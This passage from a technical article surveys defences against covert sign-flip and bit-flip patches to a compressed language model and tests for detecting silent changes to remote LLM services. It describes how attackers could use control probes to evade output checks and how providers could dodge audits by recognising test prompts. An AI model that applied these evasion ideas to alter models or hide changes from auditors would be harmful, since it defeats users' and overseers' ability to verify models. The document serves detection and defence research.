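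A hash avoids this problem but takes up space. A 32-bit hash for every group would make the MLP weights 22% larger, while one for every row of 4,096 weights would add only 0.7%. Checking the hashes also takes time. On a laptop, text generation is usually limited by how fast the processor can read the weights from memory, and each token requires reading nearly all of them. A complete check would therefore take at least about as long as generating one token, which is practical every few minutes but not after every token.

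A defender can also check the model's output on a fixed test input. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, describe one such defence, LM-Fix, which compares the final layer's numbers with a stored reference and increases memory use by up to 5%. They object that LM-Fix misses flips with little effect, and that an attacker who knows the test input could choose flips that don't change the model's output on it. Sign search is well suited to this evasion because an attacker could use the test input as a control probe.

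### Making damage less severe, and finding it

*Rotated Robustness* presents a method that makes flips less harmful instead of detecting them. Flips are most damaging on weights that multiply unusually large inputs. In one layer of a small model, OPT-125M, one input reached about 6 while the surrounding ones were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. The method mixes the inputs so that no single weight multiplies the whole of a large one. With X for the inputs, W for the weights and Q for a rotation,

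XW = (XQ)(QᵀW),

so rotating both leaves the result unchanged before rounding. If a layer has 4,096 inputs, full mixing spreads an input of 6 into 4,096 pieces of size 6 / √4,096 ≈ 0.09.

Without protection, an attacker using gradients needed 2 to 18 flips to push perplexity above 100 on the eight models tested. With the rotation, this took 79 flips on OPT-125M and 99 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and perplexity on the other six models stayed below 100 throughout the 100-flip test. The rotation added less than 0.6% to storage, 5 to 14% to the time to process a prompt, and 0.5 to 10% to the time to generate each token.

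Rotation can't simply be added to Bonsai 8B. Mixing two weights of 0.02 gives (0.02 + 0.02) / √2 ≈ 0.028 and (0.02 − 0.02) / √2 = 0, and a binary group can't store zero or two different magnitudes. Rounding the results back to plus or minus one scale would lose much of the model's accuracy. A publisher could instead rotate the weights before compressing them, and PrismML already stores its second-generation models in a rotated form. In the tests, an existing rotation designed only to improve compression protected most of the models about as well as the new one. PrismML's rotation may also offer some protection, but nobody has measured it.

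Rotation wouldn't prevent a Bankai patch, because row flips still work on rotated weights and a search can measure their effects just as easily.

BitFlipScope locates damage after it has happened. If a clean copy is available, it runs both models on the same text and looks for the first layer where their internal states diverge. It then hashes the matrices in that layer and fully compares only those whose hashes differ. Karamat and colleagues estimate that this reduces the work for a 16-layer model from 1.88 billion comparisons to 16.8 million. They argue that comparing entire models is often impractical because large models are slow to move and read, but this argument is weak when the file is 1.15 GB.

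Without a clean copy, BitFlipScope makes each layer's contribution up to 40% larger or smaller and measures how much the model's loss changes. A damaged layer stands out because making its contribution larger increases the loss sharply, while making it smaller reduces the loss. Switching off the faulty layer then restores much of the lost accuracy on MMLU:

| Model, 8-bit weights | Before the flip | After one flip | With the faulty layer off |
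|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

These flips nearly destroyed the models, which makes them the easiest kind to find. Karamat and colleagues chose them for their large effects and tested four layers in each model. A sign patch spreads small changes over several layers, and the search that finds it rejects changes that do much harm, so the loss would probably show no clear outlier. Switching off a whole layer to remove such a patch would do far more damage than the patch.

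None of these tests of runtime defences used binary weights. A useful first test would be to apply Saravanan's and Benjamin's published patches to Bonsai 8B and run BitFlipScope on the result, since the locations of the changes are already known.

### Why benchmark scores are a weak check

Comparing a model's benchmark scores with the published ones is simple but can miss a patch. Neagari's patches made no significant difference to scores on any of Benjamin's four benchmarks. A benchmark records only whether an answer is right, and a patch can change a few answers that the benchmark doesn't cover. An attacker could also use the benchmark's questions as control probes, so that the search rejects flips that would lower the score.

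Saravanan's 60-probe patch changed no rankings among the five controls, but it shifted all five logit gaps by between 0.16 and 1.30. A user who had stored the original model's gaps for a few unrelated prompts could have detected the patch, if the software and hardware were similar enough to give nearly the same numbers each time.

This test can miss very small changes. A 16-bit floating-point logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 1/64, or about 0.016, so a typical Neagari flip, with an effect of perhaps 0.0001, could be lost to rounding. The combined effect of hundreds of flips might still be detectable.

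### Testing a remote service

Anyone who has the file can hash it, so tests of this kind are most useful when the model runs on someone else's server. There, the user can't tell which file the server loaded, and file signatures don't help because, as Sharif notes in a proposal for an internet standard, they don't cover a model's outputs.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cheap test for changes in an LLM service. The test sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary slightly between requests, partly because servers process different requests together, so the test averages about ten responses from each of two dates and measures the difference between the averages. It then repeatedly shuffles the responses between the two dates and recalculates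 the difference. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the service has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues compared this with two other tests on 290 altered versions of five models. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The pruning column shows the smallest share of weights that they could set to zero while the AUC stayed at 0.9 or above:

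| Test | Overall AUC | Smallest pruning detected | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | 6% | $332 |
| Comparison of generated text | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

The log-probability test also detected a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues didn't test sign flips, but the pruning result allows a rough comparison. Setting a random 0.1% of weights to zero typically changes a matrix's output by about 3% of its length (√0.001). Flipping the 380,928 signs in the 60-probe patch changes the output by about 1.7%, averaged over all the MLP matrices. That is about half the change from the smallest pruning they tried, and the test might well detect it.

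Detection is less likely with the settings they used on real services. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and reported a change only if the average difference in log probability was above 1.0 and far outside the service's usual variation. Saravanan's control gaps mostly moved by well under 1.0. The strict threshold avoids false alarms but would probably miss many sign patches.

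In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, returned log probabilities. They therefore developed a test that needs only the output tokens. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. These prompts sit on the decision boundary, where Benjamin's improved fitness function also concentrates its search.

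The test works because of temperature, a setting that determines how much randomness the service uses in choosing tokens. With a gap of G between the two leading tokens and a temperature of T, the model chooses the leading one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−G/T)).

When the two tokens are tied, each appears half the time. Suppose a patch moves the gap between their logits to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's share rises only to 51%, a change too small to notice in ordinary use. At 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, so the model gives one answer almost every time instead of a mixture of two.

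The program sends many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Whenever it checks the service, it samples five of these prompts three times each. In tests on altered models, the method had an AUC of 0.9 overall and 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning. It found usable prompts on 73 to 78% of 131 commercial services. During 23 days of monitoring 53 services, it detected eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model.

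Both tests compare a service with its own past, so they can't detect a patch that was there from the start. They also can't distinguish a patch from a software update. Testing whether a service runs the published model requires a reference copy, which is easy to get for Bonsai 8B. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test in which the user generates many answers with the reference model, scores them and finds where the service's answer ranks among them. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so if the ranks cluster over many prompts, the models probably differ.

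That test also uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send them to the original model. A one-letter prompt asking for a single token is easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their log-probability test. They also found that one route to OpenAI's models had started to require at least 16 tokens of output.

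### Which defence works against whom

No signature or hash can stop users from editing a copy they hold, since they can skip the verification. A signature only prevents them from passing off the edited copy as PrismML's to someone who checks. The table therefore covers the cases in which someone else changes the model:

| Defence | File altered before download | Bits flipped in memory | Model changed on a remote server |
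|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest and full comparison with the original | Finds undeclared changes | No | No |
| Hash from a trusted source | Yes | Only if repeated in memory | No |
| Publisher's signature | Yes, if the user checks whose it is | Only if repeated in memory | No |
| Ordinary checksum inside the file | Accidental damage only | Only if repeated in memory | No |
| Random sample of 10,000 groups | Large patches, about half the time | Very unlikely to find a few flips | No |
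| Group or row hashes while running | Only if the stored hashes are trusted | Yes, after a delay | Only if the operator is honest |
| Rotated weights | No | Reduces damage at 8 bits, untested on binary weights | No |
| BitFlipScope without a clean copy | Severe damage only | Severe damage only | Only for the operator |
| Benchmark scores | Large changes only | Large changes only | Large changes only |
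| Log-probability and tied-token tests | Unnecessary if a hash is available | Possibly, untested on sign flips | Changes since the first measurement |
| Rank test against a reference copy | Unnecessary if a hash is available | Possibly, untested on sign flips | Yes, if the change is large enough |
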